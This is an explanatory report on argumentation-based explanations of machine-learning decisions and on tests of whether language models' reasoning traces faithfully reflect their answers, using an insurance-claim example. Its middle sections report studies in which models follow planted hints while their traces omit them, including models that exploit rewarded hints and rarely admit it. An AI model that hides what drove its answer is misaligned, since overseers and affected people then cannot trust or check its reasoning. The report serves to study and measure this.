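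Albini and colleagues also ran a study with 72 people, most of them without expertise in machine learning:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Choose the topic that fits a word cloud | Over 97% chose a topic the filter strongly supported |
| Choose which of four phrases best matches a word cloud | 65.5% correct |
| Predict the topic from the strongest supporter and attacker | Over 80% correct |
| Choose which of two words fits a filter | 85% chose the supporter |

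Participants also rated DAX as giving more insight into the network than LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that score only the inputs. They trusted it more than SHAP, but not significantly more than LIME.

Albini and colleagues used only articles that the network had classified with more than 95% confidence, so that a poor prediction wouldn't make a good explanation look bad. But people are more likely to dispute uncertain decisions, which the study excluded. News topics also suit word clouds unusually well, because a filter that responds to "stock prices" is easy to label. There is little other evidence to compare with these results. In *Argumentation and Machine Learning*, Rago, Čyras and colleagues (2024) call the lack of user studies a crucial gap in the whole field.

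### Random forests and transformers

A random forest is easier to read as arguments because its parts already have a readable meaning. It combines the answers of many decision trees, each of which sorts a case by a series of questions. One path through a tree might be "there is mould and no plumber's invoice, so refuse", which a person can dispute. The difficulty is the number and size of the trees. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Explaining Random Forests using Bipolar Argumentation and Markov Networks (Technical Report)*, represent the forest's decision as an argumentation problem and look for sufficient and necessary reasons. Sufficient reasons guarantee the outcome whatever the other facts are, and necessary reasons are those without which it would not occur. They generalise both ideas with a Markov network, a probabilistic model of how variables depend on one another. Finding these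 reasons exactly takes too much computation in large forests, so they approximate them, and they report only preliminary experimental results.

None of these methods covers a complete transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Rago and colleagues found that research combining argumentation with machine learning mostly uses simpler models and small datasets. Potyka's translation doesn't apply directly to transformers, because their attention layers recalculate the weights between words for every text. A connection that is strong for the tenant's file may be almost absent for her neighbour's, so the network as a whole has no fixed set of links to label as attacks and supports. Someone could still draw a graph for one text, as DAX does for one prediction, but it is not yet known whether anyone could read it.

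### What a hidden node claims

For a small network, the translation has an advantage over asking a model for its reasons. If the postcode is an input, the graph must include it and every path from it to refusal, so a regulator could find these paths even if the insurer had never mentioned the postcode. A version that shows only the three strongest arguments could still omit the postcode if its influence is spread across many weak links.

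The input and output nodes are also easy to state as claims. The tenant can object that the mould input should be 0.2 because the patch is mostly soot. But if the graph shows hidden neuron 7 supporting refusal with a strength of 0.82, she can't deny this or offer evidence against it, because neuron 7 doesn't yet stand for a claim.

Even the labels "attack" and "support" depend on what the node means. Suppose neuron 7 outputs 0.82 and its link to refusal has a weight of +2, so it adds 1.64 to the total. Reversing the signs of its bias and all its incoming weights changes its output to 0.18. If the weight of its link to refusal also changes to −2 and the bias of refusal rises by 2, the neuron and the extra bias together still add 2 − 0.36 = 1.64. The two networks give the same score for every file, but in the second, everything that supported neuron 7 attacks it, and neuron 7 attacks refusal.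 It is as if the node had changed from "the damage was gradual" to "the damage was not gradual". The calculation doesn't show which of these the node means, or whether it means either.

The base scores are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Kim and Lee object that a base score should be an argument's strength before anyone considers the evidence, whereas a network starts training from random values. Training then adjusts the biases to improve the network's final predictions, so the bias of neuron 7 need not be a sensible initial strength for the argument about gradual damage.

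An analyst can give neuron 7 a meaning by looking at the files that activate it most, much as DAX does with phrases. If those files all show mouldy walls, the analyst may label it "gradual damage". But if most of them also come from the tenant's postcode, "claim from a bad area" would fit equally well. To choose between the labels, the analyst can compare the weights from the mould and postcode inputs and check how the neuron responds to files from other areas that show mould. Until the analyst has done this, the tenant shouldn't have to argue against the label as if it were the network's reason.

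## Testing whether the recorded argument produced the answer

An analyst can check a label such as "gradual damage" by changing the file and watching how the neuron responds. The same test works for any record of a model's reasoning. If the refusal depends on the mould, as the graph shows, changing the mould should change the refusal.

The insurer can test whether the advice depends on the mould in the file by editing the photograph to show a clean wall. It can also leave the file unchanged and edit the sentence about mould in the reasoning trace, which tests whether the advice depends on what the model wrote. The results may differ because a model can base its advice on the photograph without using its own sentence about the mould.

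Both tests need a control because a model's advice can vary between runs on the same file. If the model refuses in 18 of 20 runs on the original file and 17 of 20 on the edited one, the edit probably had little effect.

### What each test can establish

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) edited the reasoning traces of Claude models. According to Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*, they cut traces short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased the text, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks. Researchers also delete steps, or plant an influence in the prompt and look for it in the trace.

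| Test | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a step | The answer depended on the step being there | The step was idle, or the model restored it or had another reason |
| Replace a step with a false one | The answer depended on the step's content | The model ignored the step, or noticed the error and corrected it |
| Paraphrase the trace | The answer depended on the exact wording | The wording carried nothing extra, but the content may still matter |
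| Cut the trace short | The missing steps mattered | The model had settled its answer, or could finish without writing |
| Plant a hint in the prompt | The hint had an influence, which the trace should mention | The hint had no visible effect, so the trace has nothing to disclose |

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested false steps on a large scale. For questions a model had answered correctly, they made one step of the trace false, removed everything after it and had the model continue. Gemma 2 9B followed the false step to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on school word problems, 22.3% on the general-knowledge exam MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Its normal accuracy on these sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so it relied more on the written steps when the questions were harder for it.

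Jia and Mu attribute nearly all of the variation they could explain to task difficulty. The kind of mistake also seems to matter, at least in arithmetic. On hard multi-step sums, false numbers led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time, compared with at most 24.2% for false statements in words.

When the model reached the right answer despite a false step, it had either ignored the step or explicitly corrected it. A second language model judged which had happened, but changing that model's instructions moved the share of steps judged to be ignored from 4.0% to 89.2%, so only the rate of wrong answers is dependable. Jia and Mu also stress that their test shows whether the text constrains the answer, not whether it describes the computation inside the model.

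The step from mould to refusal is easy, so a model might well ignore a false sentence saying the wall is clean and refuse again because of the photograph. That refusal wouldn't show that the mould was irrelevant. To test that, the insurer would also have to edit the photograph.

Another test edits the model instead of the text. Tutek and colleagues (2025) train a model to forget the content of one reasoning step, then ask it to answer without writing a trace. The step counts as faithful if the answer changes (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*). The model can't simply restore the missing content, but the test only works when the model gives the same answer with and without a trace.

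### When either of two reasons would be enough

Suppose the insurer runs its model on four versions of the tenant's file:

| Photograph | Postcode | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Mould | The tenant's | Refuse |
| Clean wall | The tenant's | Refuse |
| Mould | Another area | Refuse |
| Clean wall | Another area | Pay |

The model still refuses payment if only the mould is removed from the tenant's real file, or if only the postcode is changed, but it pays if both edits are made together. Either factor was therefore enough for a refusal, and each hid the effect of the other. A checker who tried the two edits only separately would wrongly conclude that neither factor had influenced the refusal.

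The remedy is to remove the reasons together, as with duplicated arguments in a QBAF, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten premises give 45 pairs and 1,023 non-empty sets. A practical checker would start with premises that support the same conclusion and with the features most likely to bias the model. If a trace repeats a claim, the checker would also need to remove every occurrence together.

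Even a joint test can't show whether the model used both reasons on the original file, or used the mould and would have used the postcode only if the mould were missing, because the four results would be the same. The tenant can still learn from them that winning the argument about mould would not have got her paid.

### Comparing stated support with measured dependence

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) measures dependence throughout a trace instead of testing one step at a time. It compares what each step needs, based on its meaning, with what the model uses when it writes the step.

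To represent the meaning of the reasoning, they have a language model build a semantic reasoning graph. Each step and the final answer have a support set, which is a minimal set of earlier steps that, together with the problem, is enough to derive them. If any member were removed, the rest would not be enough. Steps with a path to the answer are "answer-reaching", and the rest are "off-path".

The semantic graph, H, is one of five views of the same trace. Each view specifies which earlier steps the model may see when it predicts a given part:

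| View | For an answer-reaching step | For an off-path step | For the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | All earlier steps | All earlier steps | All steps |
| F_Y | All earlier steps | Its support | All steps |
| H | Its support | Its support | Its support |
| H_Y | Its support | None | Its support |
| B | None | None | None |

Moving from F to B removes context in stages. If the model's predictions change at some stage, the model had been using the context removed there.

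To measure the change, a program gives the model the problem and the permitted steps, then records the probabilities it assigns to each next token of the text it originally wrote. It compares two sets of probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when they are identical and grows as they move apart. Each step and the answer get two numbers, added up over their tokens:

- D₁ = KL(prediction from all earlier steps ‖ prediction from the support only)
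- D₂ = KL(prediction from the support only ‖ prediction from no earlier steps)

Unfaithfulness is D₁ / (D₁ + D₂), the share of the dependence that goes beyond the stated support. For the whole trace, the program adds up all the D₁ and D₂ values before dividing. Inefficiency is the share of the total that belongs to off-path steps.

Suppose the answer is a single token, "refuse" or "pay". The model assigns "refuse" a probability of 0.9 given the whole trace, 0.8 given only the support and 0.5 given no steps. Then D₁ = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.037. D₂ is about 0.193, so unfaithfulness is 0.037 / (0.037 + 0.193), or 16%.

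Liu and colleagues tested five models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Ministral 3 and Llama 3.1 families. The tasks were competition mathematics (MATH), harder olympiad problems (Omni-MATH-2) and questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles (2WikiMultiHopQA). To see whether the score detects hidden influences, they also gave the models secret help, either the answer or an outline of the solution, with instructions not to mention it. These are the unfaithfulness scores for Qwen3 30B:

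| Prompt | Part scored | MATH | Omni-MATH-2 | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Answer | 3.1% | 2.9% | 5.5% |
| Secret answer | Answer | 5.0% | 6.2% | 7.7% |
| Secret outline | Answer | 3.4% | 4.0% | 6.1% |
| Ordinary | Whole trace | 17.7% | 19.7% | 26.0% |
| Secret answer | Whole trace | 17.2% | 19.6% | 24.2% |
| Secret outline | Whole trace | 18.9% | 20.5% | 32.8% |

With an ordinary prompt, 74% to 82% of the measured dependence fell within the support that the meaning of the steps required. Agreement was closer for the answer than for the steps leading to it. As Liu and colleagues had predicted, the secret answer mainly affected the answer's score, and the secret outline mainly affected the score for the whole trace.

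These figures come from traces written in a fixed format, with a subgoal, reasoning and result for each step. When Qwen3 30B wrote without this format, unfaithfulness on MATH rose to about 28% for the whole trace and 9% for the answer. Replacing the extractor made little difference.

Unfaithful answers also tended to be uncertain, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. But unfaithfulness had no consistent relationship with whether the answer was right, so an insurer can't use accuracy instead of the test. Training for faithfulness helped only a little. Fine-tuning Qwen3 4B on its own correct solutions raised its unfaithfulness on MATH from 17.3% to 19.8%, and an objective designed to improve faithfulness brought it down to 19.7%. Combining that objective with the removal of off-path steps gave 18.3%.

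The minimal support sets cause a problem when reasons are redundant. Suppose the trace cites both the mould and a moisture reading as signs of gradual damage, and either would be enough. The graph can include only one of them. If it includes the mould but the reading also makes the model more confident, the score counts that extra confidence as unfaithful, even though the trace gives the reading as a reason. This matters more for insurance files than for proofs, because further evidence can strengthen a conclusion that already has enough support.

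The score also leaves out the postcode's direct influence on the refusal, which worries the tenant most. The file is part of the problem, which the model sees in every view, so a refusal that comes straight from the postcode adds nothing to D₁. A secret answer in the prompt probably raises the score only indirectly. It makes the answer easier to predict without the trace, so the supporting steps add less and D₂ falls.

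Finally, removing steps from the prompt approximates the exact calculation, which would average over everything those steps might have contained. The program instead gives the model a trace with gaps, which is an unusual kind of text.

### Planting a hint

Editing the trace cannot reveal an influence that the trace never mentions, such as a postcode. To find out how often models omit such influences, researchers put one into the prompt.

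*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) started this line of work. It added biasing features to questions from BIG-Bench Hard. One such feature was a set of worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. The features changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention these features. The online post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes the logic as comparing similar cases where the explanation stays roughly the same but the answer changes. In such cases, something other than the explanation must affect the answer.

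Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young, they added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning trace mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. The traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so even a detailed trace can omit what changed the answer. In another experiment, models rewarded during training for exploiting hints used them more, but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

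Young repeated the test on 12 open models, with 498 questions and hints that always suggested a wrong answer. The models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases. Their traces acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. Model size made little difference to this rate.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues had reported. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient and the model itself may have changed. The judging method certainly matters. Young also scored the same traces with a keyword search, followed by a panel of three models for those without a match:

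| Hint | Claude as judge | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system's expected answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answers | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword search counts any trace that mentions the professor, while Claude had to decide whether the answer depended on the professor's opinion. Because the judging rules differ in this way, a rate means little unless the rule is reported with it.

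The final answer may also omit an influence acknowledged in the trace. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. A tenant who receives only the model's final explanation could therefore miss an influence that the insurer could see in the trace.

Some of a hint's apparent influence may be chance, because a model that is unsure and guesses again will sometimes pick the hinted option without using the hint. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using wrong hints on open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without them. As a further check, *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) alters the hint to distinguish a model that only mentions it from one whose answer depends on it.

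*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts a hint at the beginning of the model's reasoning trace, as if the model had written it. If the hint changes the answer, the researchers ask the model about the change and check whether it discloses the hint.

For models released in 2026, the most useful comparison is between simple and complex hints. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot and Hao, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 60 questions that each model could usually answer. It measured how often a model followed a simple hint to a wrong option without mentioning the hint, then subtracted how often the model chose that option with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, which needed a calculation to decode, it was at most 5 points. But the models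 rarely followed the complex hints, so the small difference doesn't show that they would have mentioned the hints if they had followed them.

### Why hint tests may understate faithfulness

Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint tests do not distinguish unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones. A model's computation is spread over many parts of the network, and any readable account has to leave something out. In their hint test on three small models, at least 80% of the traces did not mention the hint, yet many of these traces passed other tests. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of these traces that the forgetting test could assess contained a step that mattered to the answer.

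They also sampled many traces for each question. If n samples follow the hint and c of them mention it, the chance that a random selection of k samples includes at least one mention is:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 of 16 samples mention the hint, the chance of getting at least one mention is 12.5% with one sample and 45% with four. The score always rises with more samples if some mention the hint and others don't, so a rise alone doesn't prove that the omissions were innocent. Zaman and Srivastava point instead to the contrast between types of hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B scored close to 90% at 16 samples, but extra samples made little difference for hints in metadata or visual markers.

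An unmentioned hint may also affect the answer through the trace. Zaman and Srivastava found evidence that hints changed what the models wrote, and that the changed text then affected the answer. For instance, if the postcode led the model to write S and omit U, each sentence about mould would have contributed to the refusal. The insurer could test for this by attaching the trace written for the tenant's file to an otherwise identical file from another area. If the model then refuses more often than it normally does for that area, the trace carried part of the postcode's influence.

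The research organisation METR argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that the usual hints are too easy, because a model can absorb "the answer is A" without writing anything and so has no need to mention the hint. METR's researchers wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty for mathematics problems that the models couldn't otherwise solve. In 21,272 traces where the model needed written reasoning to understand the clue, they found only three that may have neither shown the main steps nor mentioned the clue. A trace that works through "7 + 8 × 2" correctly passes even if it says that the expression came from a dream, so this standard is looser than the one Chen and colleagues used.

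METR also built a detector to determine from the problem, the trace and the final output whether a model had used a clue. It detected 99.3% of the cases where the model had used one and correctly identified 96.2% of the cases where it hadn't. It did almost as well on the easiest clues, even though the traces often didn't mention them.

These arguments are convincing for reasoning that a model needs to write down, but it can use a postcode as easily as the hint "the answer is A", without writing down either. METR's detector also had an advantage, because a model that takes the answer to a hard problem from a clue will usually lack a proper derivation. In the tenant's case, S provides a complete argument for refusing, so a detector would find no gap. Even if one trace in 16 mentions the postcode, that doesn't help a tenant who receives one of the other 15.

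### Testing concepts inside the network

Another approach looks for dependencies among the model's internal concepts rather than in its text. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz, 2026) starts with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to describe a model's activity using a few active features at a time, and treats these features as concepts. For each prompt, 13 of the 256 features are active.

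The researchers take the 64 most frequently active features and fit a linear model that predicts each one from the others. A penalty discourages loops, and the remaining weights form a graph with 226 to 260 edges, depending on the dataset. To test the graph, they set a feature with many outgoing edges to zero, measure the average effect on the features it points to, and divide that by the effect of zeroing a random feature. The average ratio, which they call the Causal Fidelity Score, was 5.65. Features chosen for how much their activity varied scored 3.38, and random features scored 1.03.

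However, the researchers calculate these effects in the fitted linear model, without running the language model again. The score therefore shows which features matter in the graph, not whether the graph matches the network. It also favours features chosen using the graph, because many random features have no outgoing edges and so no effect. The researchers did not measure whether any answer changed. They used GPT-2 Medium, which is tiny by current standards. Their method also averages the model's activity over the whole prompt, so it can't show the order in which concepts arise.

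A stronger test would be to switch off a feature in the running network and check whether the answer changes. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) moves in this direction by switching off the concepts that the written reasoning shares with the model's direct answer. If the direct answer doesn't depend on those concepts, the overlap was only a resemblance.

Jia and Mu's results show why this step is necessary. They could predict from Gemma's internal activity whether the model would follow a false step, but pushing the activity along the direction used for the prediction did not change what the model did. A feature that reliably signals "gradual damage" may likewise have no effect on the refusal.

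### Scoring a graph with ten links

Suppose the insurer's recorded graph has ten links. A checker tests each link over many runs by changing the claim at its start and seeing whether the claim at its end changes. Six links pass. Two more, which connect the mould and the moisture reading to gradual damage, fail when tested separately but pass when the checker removes both reasons together. The last two have no measurable effect.

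The checker then tests twelve features of the file that the graph leaves out. Four of them, including the postcode, change the advice.

| Question | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| How many recorded links pass individually? | 6 / 10 | 0.60 |
| How many pass once joint tests count? | 8 / 10 | 0.80 |
| How many of the known influences does the graph include? | 8 / (8 + 4) | 0.67 |

The 0.67 is probably too high, because it counts only the omissions that the checker thought to look for. A checker who tested nothing outside the graph would have reported 8 / 8. The insurer should therefore publish the list of features tested along with the score.

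The score also gives every influence equal weight. Suppose the postcode changes the probability of refusal by 40 percentage points, the other three omitted features change it by 5 points each, and each of the eight confirmed links changes the claim it points to by 5 points. The graph then accounts for 40 of the 95 points, or 42%. Adding effects this way is crude because they can overlap, but it shows that a graph can include most of the influences and still miss the largest. If the postcode were the only omission, the unweighted score would be 8 / 9, or 0.89, but a tenant relying on the graph would still dispute the claims about mould instead of the use of the postcode.

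## Challenging the argument through questions, replies and debate

The tenant cannot run the insurer's model on edited files, but she has the written argument for refusal. She can question it, answer the insurer's replies or ask a judge to hear both sides. These methods test whether the argument is good, not whether it led the model to refuse.

### Questions for an argument from sign

An argument scheme is a common pattern of argument, and each scheme has critical questions that test arguments of its kind. The philosopher Douglas Walton catalogued dozens of these schemes. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024), in *Critical Questions Generation*, trace the idea to the "topics" of Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, which linked premises to conclusions much as warrants do.

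The first step of S, from mould to gradual damage, is an argument from sign:

- Premise: there is mould on the wall.
- Premise: where there is mould, the water has generally been there for weeks.
- Conclusion: the damage was gradual.

The second premise is the warrant that the model left unstated. Knowing the scheme helps an analyst reconstruct the warrant, because the scheme determines the warrant's form.

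Walton gave this scheme two critical questions, which *Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning* (1998) quotes. One is how strongly the sign correlates with the event, and the other is whether different events would account for the sign more reliably. The table adds a question about the premise, and that question applies to any argument.

| Question | Applied to S | Effect of a bad answer for the insurer |
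|---|---|---|
| Is the sign there? | Is the dark patch mould, or is it soot? | Attacks the premise |
| How strong is the correlation? | How often does mould appear within days of a leak? | Undercuts the step, as U does |
| Would another event explain the sign better? | Could condensation from a cold wall have caused the mould? | Undercuts the step, because the mould then says nothing about the leak |

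The questions differ for other arguments in the case. Argument A relies on the tenant's report, so it is an argument from position to know. The insurer can ask whether she was in a position to see the pipe burst, whether she is honest, and whether she said "burst" or the call handler chose the word. If the insurer brings in the expert on damp, D is an argument from expert opinion. The tenant can then ask whether the expert's field covers mould growth, what exactly the expert said, and whether other experts agree.

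According to Godden and Walton (2007), standard accounts hold that successfully using a scheme creates a presumption in favour of the conclusion and shifts the burden of proof to the objector. Once the insurer has stated S, the refusal stands provisionally and the tenant has to respond. Demanding a laboratory report from her at this point would be unfair. A sensible rule would require the insurer to answer questions about its own warrant as soon as she asks them, and require her to offer some evidence for an unusual alternative, such as a neighbour's leaking washing machine.

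A fixed list of questions will miss some good ones. Calvo Figueras and Agerri compared questions from Walton's templates with questions that two language models wrote about the same political debates. Only 52 of the 207 valid pairings of a model's question with an argument matched a template. About 16% of the valid model questions asked what a term meant, which none of the template questions did. In the tenant's case, a question like "how many days make damage gradual under this policy?" might settle the dispute. The models asked less often about exceptions, which made up 18% of the template questions but only 3% of the models' valid ones. The tenant needs an exception for U, so she would do well to use both kinds of question.

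### How well language models ask critical questions

In that 2024 work, only 28% of the 495 questions the models generated were both relevant and valid. The models were small and are now old. A larger test came in 2025 with a shared task, in which research teams compete on the same problem and data. Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues report the results of 13 teams in *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (2025). Each team's system read 34 short texts, mostly from political debates and online discussions, and wrote three critical questions about each.

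Journalists who specialise in misinformation had already labelled a set of questions about these texts. A question was useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the text, unhelpful if it was valid but unlikely to do so, and invalid if it could not. A program gave each new question the label of the most similar question in the set. If none was similar enough, the organisers judged the new question by hand. A system's score was the percentage of its questions that were useful.

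The winning team, from the research institute ELLIS Alicante, scored 67.6, which means that 69 of its 102 questions were useful. The runner-up scored 62.7 (64 useful questions out of 102), and the better of two simple baselines scored 52.9 (54 out of 102). The program alone had counted only 51 of the winner's questions as useful, so the other 18 were not in the reference set.

*ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning method. One language model, the Questioner, writes eight questions, four with the text's argument schemes in the prompt and four without. Another, the Judge, selects three. It is prompted to treat a repeated question as important and to choose the best version of it. The winning run used GPT-4o for both roles. On the automatic measure, GPT-4o scored 50.0 and a run with two small open models scored 36.3.

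Selecting the questions was the weak point. In a development test with Llama 3.1 8B as the Questioner, picking three of the eight questions at random gave 55.9% useful questions, and using a small model as the Judge raised this to 59.3%. A perfect selector with access to the labels would have reached 93.5%. The Questioner had therefore usually written at least three useful questions, but the Judge often failed to pick them.

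Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, found the same weakness. They asked language models to label questions as useful, unhelpful or invalid, and measured their agreement with human labels using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. No model scored above 0.1. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet only had to match new questions to ones that people had labelled, it reached 0.57, about the same as the agreement between two human annotators (0.54). On this evidence, an insurer shouldn't let a model decide which of the tenant's questions deserve an answer, although newer models may do better.

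The guidelines for annotators list five faults that make a question invalid. In the insurance case, they might look like this:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Bad reasoning | "Why does the insurer believe that the pipe burst?" (it doesn't) |
| Unrelated to the text | "Should tenants have to buy insurance?" |
| A new concept | "Did the landlord use cheap plaster?" |
| Too general | "What evidence supports this argument?" |
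| Not critical | "What does the policy exclude?" |

In one text from the shared task, Hillary Clinton defended her position on a trade agreement without naming it, and many systems made up which one she meant. In another, the moderator of a presidential debate accused Donald Trump of having lied for years. Many systems wrote questions for Trump that treated the accusation as true, when they should have questioned the moderator.

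Three of the four best teams used argument schemes, but schemes also made the questions more alike. The winning team limited this effect by leaving schemes out of half its prompts. Variety alone was not enough for a good score, since the team with the most varied questions scored lowest (38.2).

### Rules for a formal dialogue

A formal dialogue has rules for deciding when the insurer has answered well enough and who wins if neither side can prove its point, which a list of questions doesn't have. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that such rules specify the permitted moves, the players' commitments, what counts as relevant and when the dialogue ends. A commitment is a statement a player has made and must defend or withdraw. The rules vary with the purpose of the exchange. The tenant and the insurer disagree about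 a fact, so they need rules for inquiry. If they were haggling over a partial payment, they would need rules for negotiation.

The grounded discussion game is a dialogue of this kind for Dung's frameworks. Bowers, Caminada and colleagues (2026), in *ABDA-NL*, describe it. A proponent defends a main argument against an opponent, and there are four moves:

- HTB(X), for "X has to be the case". The proponent opens with the main argument and later uses this move to answer challenges.
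- CB(X), for "X can be the case". The opponent challenges the proponent's latest unconceded argument with an argument that attacks it.
- CONCEDE(X). The opponent accepts one of the proponent's arguments once the opponent has retracted every argument that attacks it.
- RETRACT(X). The opponent withdraws a challenge after conceding an argument that attacks it.

The game ends when no move is possible or when an argument has come up twice. The proponent wins if the opponent has conceded the main argument, and otherwise the opponent wins. The proponent therefore has the burden of proof, and the opponent only has to maintain that the main argument might not hold.

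Suppose the tenant is the proponent and her main argument is A.

| Move | Player | Content | Why the rules allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTB(A) | Tenant | A pipe burst, so the damage was sudden | It opens the game |
| CB(S) | Insurer | The mould may mean that the damage was gradual | S attacks A |
| HTB(U) | Tenant | Mould can form within days | U attacks S |
| CONCEDE(U) | Insurer | Accepts U | Nothing attacks U |
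| RETRACT(S) | Insurer | Withdraws S | It has conceded U, which attacks S |
| CONCEDE(A) | Insurer | Accepts A | It has retracted S, the only attacker of A |

Without U, she could answer S only by repeating A. The game would then end with A unconceded, and she would lose. But if the insurer had to open with S, she would reply with A, and the insurer would lose because it could only repeat S. The game therefore resolves the deadlock from the earlier section against whoever has to open. If the insurer is relying on an exclusion, it seems right that the insurer should open.

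The expert on damp changes the result again. The insurer can now answer U with CB(D). Nothing attacks D, so the tenant has no reply, and U and A both fail. As proponent, the insurer still can't establish S, because A blocks it.

A player with a good strategy can defend an argument in this game exactly when the argument belongs to the grounded extension. The dialogue therefore always gives the same result as the earlier calculation, but it also shows the tenant which reply defeated which challenge. Like the calculation, it is limited to the arguments in the graph, so she cannot play U if nobody has written it down.

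### Exploring challenges with ABDA-NL

ABDA-NL is a web tool that presents this game in ordinary language. A user loads a scenario containing facts, assumptions and rules, and the program shows which conclusions are accepted, rejected or undecided. Its main example is *Popov v. Hayashi*, a legal dispute over who owned a baseball. The program builds 77 arguments and 24 attacks from 19 facts, 20 assumptions and 38 rules.

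If the insurer entered rules r1 to r4 from the earlier section, the tenant could click "Explain" next to "the damage was not gradual". She would see a card for A, marked as the proponent's claim. Opening it would reveal the insurer's challenge S, and opening S would reveal her reply U. She could explore every branch without having to take turns. At the end of each branch, the program marks a challenge as retracted if there is a defence against it and as standing if there isn't.

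She can also switch off an assumption or a defeasible rule, and the program shows her the consequences before she confirms. Switching off r4, the rule about fast-growing mould, would change "the damage was not gradual" from accepted to undecided and "refuse" from rejected to undecided. She would learn that her case depends on that one rule, so the insurer is likely to attack it.

To add an objection, a user describes it in plain English, and a language model proposes a formal rule. A program rejects malformed proposals, and another model call adds warnings, for instance that the rule doesn't match her request. She then sees the rule as a sentence and in formal notation, and it takes effect only if she applies it. A separate program, with no language model in it, calculates which arguments stand.

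This division of labour keeps the model from producing its own verdict, but a translation can still be wrong. Bowers and colleagues note that two runs may formalise the same request differently. For example, "The mould grew quickly" could become an exception to r1 or a new fact that no rule uses. Both versions are well formed, but only the exception would help the tenant. A tenant without training may not notice the difference until she sees that the conclusion hasn't changed. Bowers and colleagues present the system as a demonstration and report no study of how well people understand it.

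### Editing a shared argument in GroundWork

ABDA-NL starts from rules that someone has already formalised, whereas professionals more often start from a collection of documents. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which people and a language model work on the same argument graph, with Toulmin's six roles as its node types. A rebuttal can target a claim, its grounds or its warrant, so the graph records which part of the argument was attacked.

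The system keeps two graphs. A language model extracts the first from the documents, and this graph stays fixed during the analysis. The second holds the working argument, and only people can change it. The model can propose a missing warrant or a rebuttal, but neither enters the working argument until a person promotes it. An analyst can also mark a node as confirmed, questioned or rejected, or set a piece of evidence aside to test how much depends on it.

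In one of the researchers' scenarios, a medical analyst examines the claim that a redesigned cancer therapy helps patients. The system finds sixteen pieces of evidence for the claim and four against. Twelve of the sixteen come from four studies of mice, and a trial in patients found no added benefit. The argument depends on the warrant that results in mice carry over to people, which the system marks as inferred because no document states it. The analyst narrows the claim to mice. The tenant's objection to the unstated warrant about mould has the same form.

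After a change, the program counts the supporting evidence again and marks the model's earlier summaries as out of date. The model then writes the new judgement, so, unlike in ABDA-NL, no formula determines how much a successful challenge will matter.

Vink and colleagues showed GroundWork to four professionals: a consultant, a business executive, a lawyer and an immunologist. All four recognised claims, evidence and assumptions from their own work but used them in different orders. The lawyer usually starts with a claim and looks for material, while the consultant collects fragments until they form an overall view. The executive wanted from AI "a lot of remembering, but not a lot of thinking", and all four would delegate searching and organising to a model, but not professional judgement.

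The most useful finding is that two documents can play the same role in an argument but deserve very different levels of trust. For the lawyer, a Supreme Court ruling outweighs any number of lower rulings, and the immunologist discounts papers that have not passed peer review. In the insurance graph, the loss adjuster's photograph and a neighbour's recollection could both be grounds for claiming that the damage was gradual, but the links wouldn't show that one is much better evidence than the other.

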